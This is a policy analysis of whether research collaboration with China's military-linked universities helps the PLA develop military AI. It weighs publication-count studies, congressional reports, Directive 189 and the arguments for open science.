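# Whether Academic Collaboration with China's Defense Universities Helps the PLA Build Military AI

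## Defense universities, military AI and the meaning of material aid

Researchers in the United States, Europe and allied countries write papers with colleagues at Chinese universities that have ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They also teach those universities' graduates, host their staff and run institutes with them. Some officials and analysts say this work contributes to Chinese military artificial intelligence. Others reply that it is mostly published basic science, that China could get the knowledge without Western partners, and that there is little evidence of military use. The two sides often have different universities and kinds of contact in mind, and they do not always mean the same thing by "help".

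Here, a defense university is a Chinese university that the PLA runs or that has ties to the defense industry through supervision, funding or mission. These universities vary widely in how involved they are with the military.

### The universities

The PLA runs its own universities and academies. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), a survey for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, listed 52 PLA institutions. The leading research university among them is the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which answers to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. It began in 1953 as the PLA Military Academy of Engineering in Harbin, according to an IEEE profile, *National University of Defense Technology*. NUDT lists among its achievements the Tianhe supercomputers, one of which topped the world ranking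 in November 2010. Because NUDT is a PLA institution, a co-author's post there is enough to establish a military tie.

The "Seven Sons of National Defense" are harder to classify. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. All seven belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which regulates telecommunications, software and electronics and also oversees the defense industry. *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024) traces this arrangement to the Soviet system, which China copied after 1949 and in which ministries such as agriculture and health ran their own specialized universities. In 1961 a defense science commission took over seven engineering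 schools, though not quite the same seven as today (Shanghai Jiao Tong University was on the first list and later dropped off). A 1999 decision removed most universities from the specialized ministries, but the Seven Sons were among the exceptions. They moved to their present ministry in 2008.

That ministry funds them and helps choose their leaders. English-language accounts sometimes attribute this role to SASTIND, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, an agency under the same ministry. Murphy found one Chinese primary source that supports this and many that name the ministry. SASTIND did announce in 2016 that it concentrates its support for higher education on these seven universities, but it did not make clear what the support consists of.

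Joske argues that "defense university" describes the seven universities better than "civilian university", and his figures support this. Harbin Institute of Technology spent 52 percent of its research budget on defense research in 2018, and Beihang spends roughly 60 percent. Just under 30 percent of the seven universities' employed graduates go into the defense research sector each year. But nearly half of Harbin's research budget and about two-fifths of Beihang's go to work outside defense. The university's name on a joint project is therefore a reason to look closely at the project, but it does not show whether the work is part of the university's defense research.

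SASTIND helps to fund and steer many ordinary universities through "joint construction" agreements. These universities far outnumber the PLA's own schools and the Seven Sons. Murphy traces the term "joint construction" to a civilian arrangement in Guangdong Province in the early 1990s, when the central education authorities and the provincial government agreed to run two universities together. The ministries of agriculture and health later signed similar agreements. By one Chinese count he cites, 39 universities had such arrangements between central bodies and local governments in 2011, and SASTIND was a party to four of them.

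Defense involvement then grew quickly. Joske found 101 agreements since 1999 in which SASTIND or its predecessor joined other agencies in supporting 61 universities, including Tsinghua and Peking. At least 38 of the agreements date from 2016. Under them, SASTIND supports defense laboratories, helps universities join military projects and funds designated fields of study such as armament technology or materials science. One university expected about 7 million yuan, then roughly a million US dollars, for each field. As Murphy cautions, the terms probably differ between universities, so an agreement is evidence that a channel exists but little evidence of how much passes through it.

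The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, in Chengdu, shows how extensive such a university's defense ties can be. It was on the original list of seven in 1961 and now falls under the Ministry of Education. Three SASTIND agreements have covered it since 2000, and a military electronics conglomerate became one of its supervisors in 2006. About 30 percent of its research spending in 2015 went to defense. In 2016, it opened a joint college with the University of Glasgow that teaches electronics, the field of much of its defense research.

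The number of Chinese universities counted as "civilian" depends on how an analyst defines the term. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), excludes the Seven Sons and any institution under the PLA or the security ministries, but includes universities under the education ministry, even those that SASTIND supports. ASPI has since enlarged its survey, and The Strategist's *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* reports that dozens of China's top universities have deepened their research partnerships with state-owned defense manufacturers. ASPI raised its risk ratings accordingly. These ratings measure ties and the risk that comes with them, not whether any particular project contributed to a weapon.

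### Military-civil fusion

The policy behind these ties is military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian technology, firms and universities serve military needs, and the reverse. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping urged the state's arms makers to produce civilian goods, mainly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced fusion under its present name in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy, emphasizing what the civilian economy can do for the armed forces. Officials now use the term less in public, for reasons that are unclear, though McFaul and colleagues judge that the aims for the defense sector have stayed the same. A Communist Party resolution of July 2024 again sought to spur fusion by reforming defense science and industry, but gave no details or timetable, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). DefenseScoop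 (2025) quotes another passage of that report, in which US officials write that the PLA uses fusion to secure continuous support for military research from China's academic and commercial AI communities. This is good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of results. Joske, who regards the policy as a serious danger, also says that barriers remain between the military and the rest of Chinese society.

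### What the PLA wants AI for

Chinese doctrine describes modernization in three stages: mechanization (ships, tanks, aircraft), "informatization" (networks and data that connect them) and "intelligentization" (the use of AI and related technologies in war). The fullest public picture of intelligentization comes from the PLA's procurement documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), also from CSET, is based on more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

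Decision support is prominent in the PLA's requests, which include software that gathers news, social media and business data to forecast unrest or political crises, and tools that help commanders set objectives, allocate resources and choose targets. Many armed forces want such systems, but the PLA also sees them as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. In the passage quoted by DefenseScoop, US officials list uses for language models: answering decision-makers' questions, writing code for cyber operations and tailoring content for influence campaigns.

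Much of the rest concerns sensing. Target recognition involves training a model to pick out objects such as a ship in a satellite image, a camouflaged soldier in a video or a submarine in a sonar recording. Data fusion combines the output of several sensors, such as a radar satellite and a drone's thermal camera, into a single track of one object. This is difficult because the sensors differ in resolution, timing and error, and the software must determine whether two detections come from the same ship.

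Probasco and colleagues left most requests for autonomous vehicles to later work, but they found one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Reuters found a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, but could not establish whether anyone had filled it. The Decoder reports that unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft were at the center of Beijing's military parade in September 2025. The Washington Times (2026), drawing on a US Air Force translation, reports that an article in the PLA's newspaper calls the future of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized".

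A request only shows what the PLA wants. Most of these requests were small and allowed three to six months for delivery, which suggests experiments more than finished equipment. Many of the underlying problems, such as tracking an object through clutter, merging sensor data and coordinating a group of robots, are standard topics in open engineering research. Probasco and colleagues give the example of following fish migrations, a task that overlaps with detecting undersea vehicles. A foreign scientist can therefore work on a problem the PLA cares about without working on a weapon, and the project's title may not reveal its purpose.

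### The forms of contact

Joint papers are the most visible form of collaboration because publishers record the authors and their institutions. The authors may have worked side by side for years or only exchanged a few drafts by email.

Joint institutes are more durable. The Glasgow college in Chengdu is a teaching venture, but its Chinese partner also runs a fiber optics research center with the University of New South Wales. Such arrangements can involve shared equipment, regular staff exchange and students moving between the partners.

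Chinese graduates who pursue degrees abroad stay for several years and often join the daily work of a laboratory. Many do so, though most have no connection to defense universities. Murphy notes that students from China earned 17 percent of the science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded in 2020. Visiting posts are shorter and usually involve people who already have a research career. Joske reports that the PLA sent more than 2,500 of its scientists to train and work at foreign universities between 2007 and 2017, and that some hid their military affiliation. Civilian universities with defense laboratories also send people. An associate professor from one such laboratory, at Wuhan University, visited the University of Wollongong in Australia in 2010 and took part in a project with public Australian funding.

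Attending a conference is the lightest form of collaboration. The National University of Defense Technology advertises international meetings on autonomous unmanned systems, held partly online in 2021 and in Nanjing in 2023, where a visitor might only give a talk and hear a dozen others.

The form of collaboration affects what one side can pass to the other. A finished paper contains results and a description of the method. People who share a laboratory can also pick up tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down. Adding these contacts into one total would be a mistake because it would treat a conference talk and a five-year doctorate as equally helpful.

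### What would count as material aid

Material aid means help that gives the PLA an AI capability it would otherwise have lacked, had later or had in a worse form. The definition compares two histories, the one that happened and the one without the collaboration, and only the first is open to inspection. That is a large part of why the dispute has lasted. It becomes more tractable as four questions, each of which calls for its own kind of evidence:

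1. Did anything pass to the Chinese partner that was not already public?
2. Could the partner absorb it, that is, understand it and put it to use?
3. Did it reach a military system?
4. Would China have lacked it otherwise, or had it later or in a worse form?

A joint result is not public while the two groups are still working on it, so the partner has it some months before other readers do. Unreleased code and data are also non-public, as are records of what failed and a foreign colleague's unpublished judgment about which of many published methods works.

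Absorption depends on the partner's own skill, equipment and staff, which economists call absorptive capacity. A strong Chinese group can use almost anything it learns, but it is also the most likely to have worked it out without help. A weaker group might never have managed that alone, but it might not be able to use the help either. Material aid is most plausible between these extremes, when a capable partner lacks one particular piece and has no other good source for it.

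A military system may be a weapon, a sensor or a command network, including one still in development. A collaboration could reach such a system through a graduate who joins a missile company, but this matters only when something from the collaboration goes into the company's product. The graduate's job title alone does not establish that.

Whether a collaboration gives the PLA material aid depends on what the PLA would have had without it. In a hypothetical case, a European laboratory and a group at one of the Seven Sons develop software that lets a camera drone keep following a truck after it disappears behind trees. The Europeans share unreleased code and spend weeks explaining why their earlier versions failed. The Chinese group gets the software running on its own drones and improves it. One of its doctoral students then takes it to a defense manufacturer, which installs it on a reconnaissance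 drone for the PLA. The Chinese group has absorbed non-public knowledge, and that knowledge has reached a military system. But if two other Chinese groups, working only from published papers, had equally accurate software that same spring, and the manufacturer was ready to use either version, the drone would have had the same ability in the same month without the Europeans. The collaboration would then not be material aid, though a government might well want to stop it on other grounds. If the other two groups had been a year behind, the collaboration would have given the PLA the ability a year earlier, and that year would be the size of the material aid.

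A co-authored paper proves contact but does not by itself answer any of the four questions. It does not show what else the collaborators exchanged or what the Chinese side already knew, and even an acknowledgment of military funding would not show that a military system used the result. Murphy, whose own study relies on publication records, warns that they cannot show which partner led the work and that they omit secret research, for which more than 150 Chinese universities hold clearance. He also relays what he calls anecdotal accounts from colleagues in China of Chinese groups supplying labor and expensive equipment to projects that scientists at American universities designed and led. A paper from such a project could have the same author list as one from a project where the Chinese group learned the most.

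## The case that collaboration strengthens the PLA

Much of the present debate goes back to Joske's *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), a study for ASPI published a year before his survey of defense universities. The title is a saying that the PLA's newspaper has used to describe how the armed forces draw on foreign research and training. Joske searched Scopus, an international index of scholarly publications, for papers that PLA scientists had written with colleagues abroad. He found about 100 for 2006 and more than 700 for 2017, in fields that included signal processing, navigation and autonomous vehicles. He called scientific work with China generally productive, but objected that universities were adding to the skills of a rival military, often with public money, and treating the PLA much like any other Chinese partner.

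Other authors applied his reasoning to more institutions. *Under the Radar*, Stoff and Tiffert's 2020 chapter for the Hoover Institution, examined the Seven Sons. Two congressional reports went further. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set up in 2023 to study competition with China, and the House education committee produced *CCP on the Quad* (2024), a majority staff report on research funded by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The select committee's *Fox in the Henhouse* (September 2025) covered newer Pentagon research. Three further counts come from outside Congress: *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025), by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company in Utah; *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (2026), by Stoff, Sava and Eads for a nonprofit that Stoff founded; and an August 2026 study by the US Air Force's China Aerospace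 Studies Institute (CASI).

These authors differ in emphasis but make broadly the same argument. China's government has told its officials and scientists to acquire foreign knowledge, and defense universities exist partly to turn knowledge to military use. Western scientists often work with these universities in dual-use fields, which have both civilian and military applications. Some of what those scientists share must therefore reach Chinese weapons.

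*CCP on the Quad* answers the objection that the results of collaboration are public anyway. It accepts that open publication is the right policy for most research, but argues that work in sensitive fields also produces practical know-how that never appears in the paper and often makes an application possible. It therefore argues that a government funding such research is paying for the expertise as well as the paper. It also points to an oddity in American rules. An American company needs a license to send certain technology to Tianjin University, which is on the Entity List, but an American professor may develop something more advanced with the university as long as the work counts as fundamental research.

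### Policy and mission

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists eight Chinese plans and directives, some of them decades old, which are ample evidence that China wants foreign knowledge. One, a circular from five ministries, encourages Chinese scholars overseas to take part-time posts in China, to do research for Chinese bodies while still abroad, and to file Chinese patents on discoveries they make at foreign institutions. Most of the documents concern technology and talent in general, and only one, a five-year plan for military-civil fusion in science, has a military purpose in its title. (One entry looks like a mistake, because its Chinese title is about marine engineering zones and the English title beside it is about parks for returning scholars.) Many governments want foreign knowledge, though, so showing a link to the armed forces requires other evidence.

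Some of the evidence comes from the PLA's own writings. In 2016, NUDT specialists in graduate education advised students going abroad to make relevance to their work in China their first criterion in choosing a foreign institution. Joske concludes that PLA scientists who gained skills in Australia and later used them in military projects are representative cases. The advice shows what the university hoped for, but not what the students chose to study or what they brought home, so calling these cases representative goes further than the evidence allows.

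Stoff and Tiffert write that because the Seven Sons serve the defense industry, it is safe to assume that these universities will consider military applications even for civilian or basic research. Stoff and colleagues later made the same assumption about China's designated defense laboratories, including their work on renewable energy and the environment. Their reasoning justifies examining a partner closely, but the joint papers are more mixed. About half of the 106 that Stoff and Tiffert found for Harbin Institute of Technology were in fields such as architecture, environmental engineering, transportation and the life sciences, much as the university's divided research budget would suggest.

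### What the counts measure

The premise about frequent contact rests on seven main counts, which differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | What it counted | Chinese side | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joske | Papers with any foreign coauthor | PLA scientists only | 2006–2017 | About 100 a year, rising to over 700 |
| Stoff and Tiffert | Papers with a US coauthor, mainly from a Chinese database | Seven Sons | January 2013–March 2019 | 254, adding up the seven universities |
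| *CCP on the Quad* | Papers crediting Pentagon funds | Any Chinese institution | 2014–2024 | 8,829, of which over 2,000 defense-linked |
| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Papers acknowledging Pentagon funds or support | Any Chinese institution | June 2023–June 2025 | About 1,400, of which over 700 defense-linked |
| Strider Technologies | Papers with a US coauthor and fewer than 20 authors | More than 50 PLA-linked institutes | January 2017–March 2025 | Nearly 2,500 in 2024 |
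| Stoff and colleagues | Papers with a US coauthor and at most 15 authors | 45 defense laboratories | January 2019–July 2025 | 1,793 |
| CASI | Events and contacts | Defense laboratories | 2015–2025 | 131 events, 713 contacts |

The total depends heavily on which Chinese institutions are counted. For testimony to Congress, Stoff counted about 27,000 American papers over six years, or some 4,500 a year, with institutions that belong to the military or support defense research. Strider Technologies' narrower list gives nearly 2,500 for 2024, and the 45 laboratories give about 270 a year. For NUDT alone, Strider found 756 papers since 2017, or roughly 90 a year. The databases and author limits differ, so the comparison is rough, but the highest annual figure is about fifty times the lowest.

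The House Select Committee on China uses one of the widest definitions of a defense-linked institution. Its "defense research and industrial base" includes PLA bodies, the Seven Sons, seven more universities with roots in the ordnance industry, the arms conglomerates, designated defense laboratories, the security services, and every university that SASTIND helps to administer. *Containment Breach*, the committee's later report on research funded by the Energy Department, uses the same definition. Because the SASTIND group includes some of China's strongest research universities, such as Tsinghua and Peking, an American who chose partners purely for their science would often choose from this list. The share of Pentagon-supported papers with a defense-linked partner, just over half, is therefore less surprising than it sounds, and it is not good evidence that the PLA is steering the choice.

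The committee's figures also vary by source. Its report gives over 700 defense-linked papers, while the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), the press release for the same report, gives about 800. The report mentions more than 300 grants; The Independent gives some 700 grants worth more than $2.5 billion. The defense-linked share is above half in both versions. Timing matters more for judging current policy, because many of the grants began before June 2023 and peer review is slow, so some of the papers reflect choices scientists made years earlier.

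The counts are also not independent of one another. The committee thanks Stoff and Eads for data and software, and its 2025 count and their 2026 study both draw on Dimensions, a commercial publication database. Agreement between the two therefore partly reflects the work of the same people.

Stoff and colleagues have the most demanding study design, since they tried to confirm that each laboratory holds an official defense designation. Their largest entry, the State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy at Central South University, is still a judgment call. It accounts for 285 of the 1,793 papers, but they found only one Chinese source that calls it a national defense laboratory, and they included it because of its history and projects. Their case is decent, because the laboratory's website still mentioned supplying materials for strategic weapons in 2019 and has since dropped the phrase. The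 House committee, by contrast, presents "national defense" as part of the laboratory's official name.

Their dollar total deserves less weight. The $943.5 million in federal research funding is the full value of every grant that the papers credit, so a single paper can add an entire award to the total. Nearly 72 percent of the money comes from the National Science Foundation, often through large multi-year awards for national centers and shared facilities. The total excludes $247 billion in contracts to run Energy Department facilities, on the grounds that including them would mislead, but the grants that remain pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

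Strider reports more than 100,000 "instances" of collaboration since 2017, but it counts each pairing of an American author with a Chinese author on a paper as one instance, so a paper by three Americans and four Chinese colleagues produces twelve. The company defends this as a measure of intensity. It also gives more weight to fields with long author lists. The PLA Army Medical University has 490 papers and 3,947 instances, about eight per paper, compared with three and a half for NUDT. Strider counts medicine and biology along with engineering, and the two PLA medical institutions among its ten busiest partners have 1,161 papers between them, compared with NUDT's 756. The institutes in its count also include the maker of China's commercial airliners.

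Contact is better measured in papers, and by that measure it has fallen. The Associated Press' *The U.S. and China Have Long Collaborated In 'Open Research'* gives Strider's figures as more than 3,500 papers in 2019 and nearly 2,500 in 2024, a drop of close to 30 percent. Strider calls the decline modest and recommends that American organizations end all scientific and engineering research with these institutes. It also sells research-security services, so it has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. That doesn't prove its figures wrong, and it publishes its definitions so others can check them, but it is another reason to prefer Strider's count of papers to its count of instances.

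Of the 131 events CASI recorded, nearly half were conferences and about a tenth, or roughly 13 over eleven years, were joint research. CASI warns that some of the claims rest on Chinese sources it cannot verify. Laboratories have reasons to advertise foreign ties to their funders and to hide them from foreigners, so the error could run either way. A log of events also omits scientists who email each other drafts. Still, CASI's breakdown helps correct the bibliographic studies by showing how much "contact" can be of the lightest kind. CASI's 713 contacts should not be added to Strider's totals, which measure something else.

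The counts show that contact is frequent, that it continued after the U.S. government began warning universities about it, and that it involves institutions with military duties. Few people on either side dispute this.

### How much of it concerns AI

*CCP on the Quad* has the clearest breakdown by field, sorting the 8,829 Pentagon-funded papers into sixteen fields. AI and autonomy has 695 papers, just under 8 percent, compared with 2,194 in advanced materials and 1,759 in biology and biotechnology. Each paper appears in only one field, so work that applies machine learning to radar or robots may be counted elsewhere. Adding control engineering, sensing and cyber, and human-machine interfaces brings the share to about 12 percent. AI and autonomy is the largest field among the 185 papers that credit the intelligence agencies, at 24 percent, though that is only about 44 papers.

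The 695 papers also include Chinese partners of every kind. The staff found coauthors from the defense research base on more than 2,000 of the 8,829 papers, and they cite a study in which the Navy's criminal investigators found such partners on about half of 5,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. If either proportion held for AI papers, about 160 to 350 Pentagon-funded AI papers had defense-linked partners over the whole period, or 15 to 35 a year. This is a guess from averages that gives a rough sense of scale, and it leaves out research that other agencies, companies and universities paid for.

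Other counts also include much work outside AI. About a third of the papers that Stoff and colleagues collected involve just three laboratories, all in materials science for aerospace. In 2025 the House committee illustrated its main count with nineteen case studies. Three come close to what the PLA wants from AI (sequential decisions, robot swarms and the search for moving targets), while most of the others deal with alloys, semiconductors, lasers and similar subjects. Strider Technologies mentions "several" papers on surveillance and target recognition with NUDT and Beihang but gives no number. The evidence on materials may well matter for a dispute about hypersonic missiles or jet engines, but it does not automatically apply to military AI, where the useful inputs are different (code, data, trained people) and where China has strong civilian research of its own.

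The AI papers could be harmful even if their share is low, because one good idea about tracking a target could be worth more to the PLA than a hundred papers on thin films. That argument depends on the particular idea, though, and the number of joint papers is not evidence for it.

The committee's treatment of "dual-use" makes this harder to see. It reasons that the Pentagon funds research to equip future soldiers, so all Pentagon-funded projects are potentially dual-use. The label therefore depends on who funded a paper, whatever its content, and applies to the 1,759 papers on biology as well as those on drones. Papers that the Pentagon funds also differ from papers that its own people write. CSET's *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* found that joint papers between department-affiliated authors and the Seven Sons were never numerous over an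 eleven-year period and had fallen since 2019. This is consistent with the House figures, most of which concern university scientists with Pentagon grants, and indicates that most of the contact occurs outside the military's own laboratories.

### From contact to weapons

The last step of the argument is probabilistic. If only one joint paper in 500 gives the PLA something of military value that it would otherwise have lacked, 2,500 papers a year would still produce five such cases annually. One can be fairly confident that these cases exist without identifying them.

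The rate of one in 500 is invented. The publication counts give the number of papers, not the rate. If the true rate were one in 50,000, the same volume would yield one case every twenty years. Estimating the rate would require sampling projects and finding out what the partners exchanged and what happened to it, which none of these studies does. Stoff and Tiffert describe their evidence as circumstantial and their sample as unscientific, and they made no technical assessment of the research. They add that some of the work may have taken place entirely in China, with an American affiliation appearing only because an author had moved by the time of publication. Stoff and colleagues call publication data "a crude measure" and suspect that many of the collaborations were informal.

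Joint papers are also not independent of one another. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, leads the list that Stoff and colleagues compiled, with 88 papers, and most of these come from one senior professor and one research group at Central South University. Their cooperation seems to have begun before 2010. Counting such a partnership as dozens of independent chances for leakage overstates the breadth of the problem. But a fifteen-year relationship is far more likely to pass on unwritten know-how than dozens of one-off papers, so concern about leakage may be better founded for a few long partnerships than for the total number of papers.

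Stoff and Tiffert describe an image-recognition method that researchers from Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Columbia University and the University of Texas at San Antonio published in 2013. One of them had taken his doctorate at Harbin and was then a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia. He later moved to Xiamen University, where his biography lists research for the Central Military Commission and two PLA departments. As is usual in such cases, the evidence does not show whether anything from Columbia entered the military projects or whether he could have done them without it.

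The House committee argues that Chinese institutions can benefit from working on Pentagon-funded projects even if they acquire no techniques, because they get an early view of where the United States is investing for future wars. This is plausible, and it could matter for a military that plans its research around an American opponent. But Stoff and colleagues found the grants' descriptions, recipients and amounts on a public government website, which Chinese analysts can also read. The added benefit would come from what a coauthor might learn about a project's direction before publication, and nobody has measured how much earlier that would be.

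Defenders of the argument can fairly say that weapons programs are secret and that outsiders will seldom see whether research is used in them. Stoff and colleagues therefore start from the premise that work with a designated defense laboratory is a critical risk whether or not the research is fundamental, and they ask what would count as an unacceptable risk if this does not. A government could adopt that position for its own grants without proving that any research had reached a weapons program. But the position is a judgment about which risks to accept, and it does not show how much collaboration helps the PLA. Secrecy would hide the military use of research whether it happened in one project in ten or one in ten thousand.

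## The case that it adds little or depends on the project

Without a known rate, two other positions remain open. The first is that collaboration gives the PLA little, because the work is public, the government already protects what is sensitive, and knowledge flows in both directions. The second is that the risk varies so much by partner, person and field that a general answer is of little use. Critics of restrictions often combine the two, but each requires different evidence. Someone who holds the second can accept that a few projects help the PLA a great deal, while someone who holds the first has to explain why those few don't matter.

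### Open research and existing safeguards

Abigail Coplin, a sociologist at Vassar College, told the Associated Press that federally funded research already has guardrails to protect classified information and anything deemed sensitive, and that open research benefits the United States as well as China. Coplin studies how the Chinese state deals with scientists, but her work focuses on biotechnology, according to ChinaFile, and her remarks included no evidence about military AI.

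Caroline Wagner, a science policy scholar at Ohio State University, and Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy, object that officials treat coauthorship "as equivalent to capability transfer". The phrase comes from their editorial in the journal Science, which they quote in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (2026). They are right that the two differ. This weakens the evidence for a large effect but doesn't show that the effect is small.

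University bodies mostly argue for a balance between security and openness. Mary Sue Coleman, as president of the Association of American Universities (AAU), urged officials to protect strategically important information while keeping fundamental knowledge in circulation, according to AAU's *Balancing science and security*. The AAU also keeps a list of safeguards already in law, which supports Coplin's point about guardrails. But some of these are recent. The defense acts for fiscal 2025 and 2026 added limits on Pentagon funding for work with listed foreign institutions, too late to affect most of the joint papers the House committee counted. The universities also have an interest in the outcome, since they receive the grants.

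JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had less of a stake. In 2019 it found that the threat to American research was real and apparently worsening, but concluded that existing ethics and disclosure practices could deal with it. In a passage that CSET quotes, the group advised against measures that would "wall off particular areas of fundamental research".

China's government objects to the whole approach. In July 2026 the Pentagon expanded its Section 1286 list, which names foreign research institutions it considers a risk, to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of continuing to "politicize, weaponize and instrumentalize" scientific cooperation, according to *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. In the reported statement, the ministry does not address what the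 listed universities do for the PLA.

### Directive 189

The American rule behind these arguments is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded work, the government is to classify it.

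The directive responded to the Soviet bloc's efforts to acquire American technology for its armed forces, in which university research was a small but significant target. It relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication were a "minor contributor". The directive also stated that American science depended on the free exchange of ideas. On this reasoning, broad controls on universities would have damaged a source of national strength while closing only a minor route for technology to reach the Soviet Union.

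Classification suited this reasoning because it limits control to particular projects. An agency must decide whether the work should be secret before it makes an award, and must review its awards periodically afterward. This leaves the job of identifying the danger to the government, which knows more about weapons than most professors do. Scientists know from the start which rules apply. Anyone, whatever their nationality, can work on a project unless it is classified, in which case they need clearance.

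Later administrations kept the policy. In February 2001, COGR (2001), a paper from an association of research universities, sought a reaffirmation of the directive, and Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed it some months later. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in June 2008, after complaints about restrictions that agencies had added since the September 2001 attacks, according to *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS reported that in 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, issued a nearly identical memorandum, which called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" for control.

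Export controls follow the same principle. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that technology arising from fundamental research falls outside the controls on dual-use exports if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy or proprietary restrictions. Researchers can share such technology with a Chinese colleague without a license. Otherwise, they may need one, depending on the technology, the recipient's nationality and employer, and the intended use.

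The exemption therefore depends on the plan to publish, whatever the subject. This weakens the claim that the government already controls anything sensitive. A method for following vehicles through cover can be very useful to an army and still count as fundamental research if the researchers plan to publish it and no agency has classified it. Coplin's guardrails work only as well as the agencies' judgment when they make an award, before anyone knows the results. The exemption also fits manuscripts better than conversations. A colleague may explain why three earlier versions failed without ever planning to publish the explanation, and it is hard to imagine anyone applying for a license first.

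The "minor contributor" finding is also less useful today than it was in 1985. It compared universities with other routes to the Soviet Union and did not measure what a route contributed to any one weapon. Contact with China is also extensive. American and Chinese scientists published about 55,000 joint papers in 2017, according to figures cited by Simon and Wagner (2025) in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. The directive itself warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. Its case for classification may still be sound, but the finding about the Soviet Union cannot show that China's gains are small.

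### The House committee's reply

The House Select Committee on the CCP rejects the label "fundamental" as a defense. One of the six universities it investigated had told it, through lawyers, that all its funding from national security agencies supported research "deemed fundamental or open". *From Ph.D. to PLA*, one of the committee's September 2025 reports, argues in reply that "fundamental" describes only an intention to publish. It concludes that the label makes research "more easily exploitable", because China's military-civil fusion system draws on open science.

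The committee is right about the label, which is a legal category and a poor measure of military value. But if openness makes the research exploitable, the PLA can exploit it without a coauthor. An engineer at a Chinese missile company could still read the paper in the same journal if the collaboration ended. Taken alone, this argument supports more secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists has raised the same difficulty from another direction, criticizing a status quo in which information must circulate widely "while somehow remaining out of reach of our adversaries".

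The committee also returns to its argument that partners learn things the paper leaves out, which does bear directly on collaboration. It lists raw data, access to laboratories, repeated experiments and prototypes, discoveries not yet patented, and early knowledge of new capabilities. A 2025 commentary in The Diplomat gives much the same answer to the defense that anyone can read a published article, and adds tacit knowledge to the list. Its example is a Navy-funded paper on planning missions for swarms, written by scientists at the University of Texas with one of the Seven Sons. The commentary infers that the Chinese partner gained access to the research process, including the choice of a decision-making model. That is a fair guess about how coauthors work, but the commentary does not show who chose the model or what the Chinese side already knew.

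The committee has shown that an unclassified project can carry military risk, and it has named things a partner could plausibly gain from working on the project but not from reading the paper. It has not shown how often Chinese partners gain these things in AI projects. The defenders of openness have shown that the law deliberately leaves such work open and that there were good reasons for this in 1985, but they have no measurements of what partners gain either.

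### Knowledge in both directions

Simon and Wagner mainly argue that collaboration benefits both countries. In their account, until about 2017 Americans supplied frontier knowledge and strong universities, while China supplied large datasets, unusual research problems and a growing number of trained scientists. China has since become a scientific leader, so they argue that cutting contact now would deprive Americans of knowledge and of a view into what Chinese laboratories are doing. They want to keep that access under a policy they call "smart openness", with safeguards for the most sensitive work.

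If the Chinese group leads a project and the Americans mainly learn from it, less know-how is likely to flow to China, which can reduce the help to the PLA. But the evidence that Chinese groups lead is stronger in some subjects than others. Wagner and Simon rely on the Nature Index, which ranks institutions by their papers in selected journals. Chinese institutions hold all of the top ten places in chemistry and eight of the top ten in the physical sciences. These rankings do not show who leads in AI, let alone who leads a particular joint project.

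More often, reciprocity affects which side benefits more without changing how much China gains. An American group might learn a better way to train robots while its Chinese partner learns a tracking method that is later used in a drone. The United States could then be better off overall even though the PLA had received material help. There is also some tension between arguing that joint research is too valuable for Americans to give up and arguing that it matters little to the Chinese. Both could be true if China's gains are mostly civilian, but someone would need to show that.

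### Judging project by project

Murphy accepts that working with the Seven Sons carries heightened risk because of their ties to the defense sector. He cites Chinese research that found a steady rise, especially since 2010, in patents the seven universities hold jointly with the defense industry. But he objects to a categorical ban that would also cover work unrelated to defense, and asks universities to consider the project, the people and the field. He thinks Directive 189 has served the United States very well. He asks, without giving an answer, whether and how it should adapt now that Chinese universities work closely with the defense sector and civilian and military technologies overlap.

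This position is easier to defend than a general claim that collaboration is harmless, because the universities do both defense and civilian research. But Murphy's paper describes the institutions and does not include a test that a dean could apply to a proposal on machine vision.

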